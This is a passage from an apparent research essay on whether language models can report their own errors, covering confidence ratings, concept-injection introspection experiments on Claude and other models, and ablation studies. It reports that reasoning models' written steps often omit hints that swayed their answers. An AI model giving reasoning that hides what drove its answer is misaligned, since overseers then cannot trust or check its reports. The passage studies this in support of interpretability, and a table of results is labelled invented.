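That would make the model a poor judge of its own errors. If it had answered 85, it might well have explained that it forgot to carry the 1, and most people would have believed it. But 85 has the right last digit, so in this model the error would more likely have come from the rough estimate, while an answer of 96 would point to the features for the last digit. The wrong answer would then be better evidence than the explanation, as GR's reading errors were. This is only one sum in one model, though, and the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

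### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, which looks like a more direct record than an explanation given afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this record is faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful record would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

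Leaving something out is a milder failure than inventing a reason, and the written steps may still have contributed to the answer. But anyone who read them to find the cause of an error would usually have missed it.

### What stated confidence tracks

It is simpler to ask the model how confident it is. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether stated confidence reflects errors that a probe can detect. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one (such as one that was off by one or ten times too large) and let the model continue. Probes distinguished altered problems from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the four models running without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 attempts each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave values close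 to the top or bottom of the scale, and answers with scores near the top were wrong about as often as those with scores near the bottom.

It seems too strong to say that the model "knows" about the errors the probes detected. The probes could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Most of their success was also already present after the model's first layer, which could hardly have redone the calculation, so they may partly have picked up superficial differences in the text. Probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. The study therefore supports the claim that stated confidence misses information present in the activations. It leaves open whether models detect their own mistakes, because the researchers planted all of the errors.

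Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Four models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each could either commit to its answer or replace it with "I don't know". Ratings on a verbal scale separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for confidence calculated from token probabilities. The ratings' AUROCs were higher for commitment than for correctness by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

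This pattern could arise even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below some threshold, the ratings would predict abstention perfectly even if they predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, but was close to chance on correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that stated confidence predicts abstention independently of token probabilities, but is a worse guide to accuracy.

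A model's stated confidence seems to reflect its readiness to answer more than whether its recall has failed. If an ablation lowered that confidence, it might only have made the model less ready to answer and no better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other experiments suggest that models have some access to information about themselves. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models with the same information to predict it too. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did.

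Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out two limits. The models' ability to predict their own responses came from special training, and a model could succeed by simulating its response, much as people can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. Such a model might correctly predict that it would give Mary Shelley's age as 21 without having any information about why it would give that answer.

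### Concepts injected into Claude

An experimenter can create the internal state that a language model's self-report should describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations as it read "Tell me about bread". He subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept of bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its residual stream and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before mentioning the word and also named the concept.

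With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. If the actual false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Even at that rate, a positive report would be nearly seven times as likely with an injection as without one (0.20 / 0.03). A denial is much weaker evidence. If every unsuccessful trial counts as a denial, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8, which lowers the odds of an injection by only about a fifth.

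Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about an error. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. By default, the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its answer must therefore have depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. The injection also led the model to claim a word it had not chosen, like the people who defended the wrong photograph.

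Anthropic has also described a small set of patterns inside Claude, each linked to a particular word, and compares them to the brain activity that people can consciously describe. If models can report only on such patterns, they should find it easier to report an injected word than the parallel method they use for addition. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two results.

### Replications and objections

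Researchers have reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and reported no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this split to different components of Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset these features to their usual values, detection fell by about three quarters, from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately, by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Naming fell by only about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model might similarly be able to report that an answer went wrong without being able to report how.

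One of the main criticisms of injection experiments, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), is that an injection may simply make a model more inclined to answer "yes". Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not answer "yes" more often. In other models, the bias seems to explain part of the effect, but some harder tests that don't rely on a yes-or-no answer still give positive results.

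Singh and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a model may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's result had held for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but these models often classed the prompts as injections too. They still failed to distinguish the prompts from injections when they could also answer "manipulated text". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not merely translate it into words.

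Which side has the better definition hardly matters for diagnosing errors. A general alarm could usefully warn a user that an answer is suspect, but it could not distinguish an invented date from an invalid inference, because either might set it off.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task that comes closer to identifying the source of an answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a false statement, such as "Rome is the capital of France", and measured how strongly each model's activations favoured Paris and Rome. The models then had to predict which of three levels each strength fell into, based on a few labelled examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct level 46% of the time for the stored fact and 54% for the false one. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. The model may therefore have relied on clues such as how familiar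 the names were, without any access to the conflict between the stored fact and the false statement in its own activations.

### Ablating the parts behind a confidence estimate

In *SCIURus* (2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues ran something close to a lesion study of self-knowledge. They collected 32 answers to each question from a model, then trained a probe on its last layer to predict the share that were correct. They treated this prediction as the model's estimate of whether it knew the answer. They then zeroed one attention or MLP sublayer at a time and recorded the effect on both accuracy and the estimate. They tested eight models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that require factual recall.

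Accuracy and the uncertainty estimate mostly responded to the same ablations. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, the size of the change in the estimate predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance, typically accounting for about a third of the variation between sublayers. A second test, which removed random sets of sublayers and used regression to estimate each one's effect, found a similar association in all but one case. Teplica and colleagues conclude that, at least for recall, the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the uncertainty about it.

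The first test ignores whether the probe's confidence estimate rose or fell. An ablation that made a model less accurate but raised the estimate would have counted as agreement, even though it would resemble a paralysed patient denying the paralysis. The second test accounts for direction and is more convincing. Both tests still remove whole sublayers, which could contain separate mechanisms for answering and for judging the answer. The probe also reads the last layer, so nearly any serious damage to earlier layers will affect it.

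Most importantly, the estimate comes from a probe that the researchers trained, not from a statement by the model, so it is not a self-report. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence ratings that models state. In Gemma 3 27B, information about confidence gathers at the line break just after the answer, and the model retrieves it when it writes its rating. Replacing the activity at that line break with an average partly disrupted the rating, while doing the same one token later had no effect. Transplanting the activity from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating even though the answer had not changed.

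The ablation changed the model's report, but it could not have affected the model's answer, which was already in the prompt. To test for a dissociation between report and performance, a researcher would also have to ablate the same components while the model answers.

### Self-report as a third measure

The proposed ablation study could do this by asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after every answer. Here are some invented results, leaving abstentions aside:

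| Version | Correct answers | Average confidence | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 72 | 0.75 |
| Lesion P | 45% | 48 | 0.75 |
| Lesion Q | 70% | 72 | 0.50 |
| Lesion R | 45% | 72 | 0.50 |

Lesion P makes the model's answers worse but leaves its reports of its errors accurate, as in a stroke patient who knows that one arm is weak. After lesion Q, the model answers as well as before, but its confidence ratings no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. P and Q form an absolute crossover, which a single resource that helps both answering and judging could not explain. Lesion R makes the answers worse without changing the model's confidence, as in a patient who denies being paralyzed. A researcher who recorded only average confidence would see no change after Q or R.

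Asking a model which kind of error it made is harder to do well. If the question was who wrote a novel, the model can correctly attribute the error to recall from the question alone, because answering it requires little else. The test therefore needs problems that involve both recall and inference, such as calculating Mary Shelley's age, and the model should give only the final number. The researcher would cause errors by ablating components needed for recall in half of the trials and components needed for inference in the other half, then ask the model which had failed. This assumes that the main study has already found ablations that selectively impair recall or inference.

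An intact copy of the model should also guess the cause of the error, given only the question and the wrong answer. Someone who sees the answer 21 can work out that it probably ignores Shelley's birthday. If the damaged model and the intact copy both identified the cause 80% of the time, the self-report would add nothing to what an outsider could infer.

The researcher can also reverse the lesion before asking the model to report on its errors, which a neurologist cannot do with a patient. If the lesion stayed in place, a bad report might only mean that it had damaged the model's ability to report. But the restored model must keep the activations stored when it answered. If it reprocessed the text from scratch, it would lose any internal trace of the error and could judge the answer only as an outside reader would.

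### Where the comparison with patients breaks

The comparison with confabulating patients is a good reason to distrust a model's fluent explanations, but it helps less with interpreting a false report.

Developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction that controls refusals from Gemma raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. A patient may deny a problem out of fear, but has not been rewarded for thousands of approved self-descriptions. An ablation that changes a model's reports may therefore have removed only a learned way of speaking. Researchers can check this by having the model rate another model's answers as well as its own. If the ablation makes the model equally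 doubtful about both, the ablation has probably changed how the model gives ratings in general.

A model also has no single earlier state that counts as a healthy baseline. The same researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. After it had learned to imitate example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one.

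A false report from an ablated model is evidence about the ablation only if the intact model reports correctly on the same questions. Doctors can treat a patient's denial of paralysis as a symptom because healthy people know whether their arms move. Researchers can always return to the intact model, but its reports about itself may already be wrong. Claude, for example, had not been ablated when it falsely reported carrying the 1 in an addition problem.
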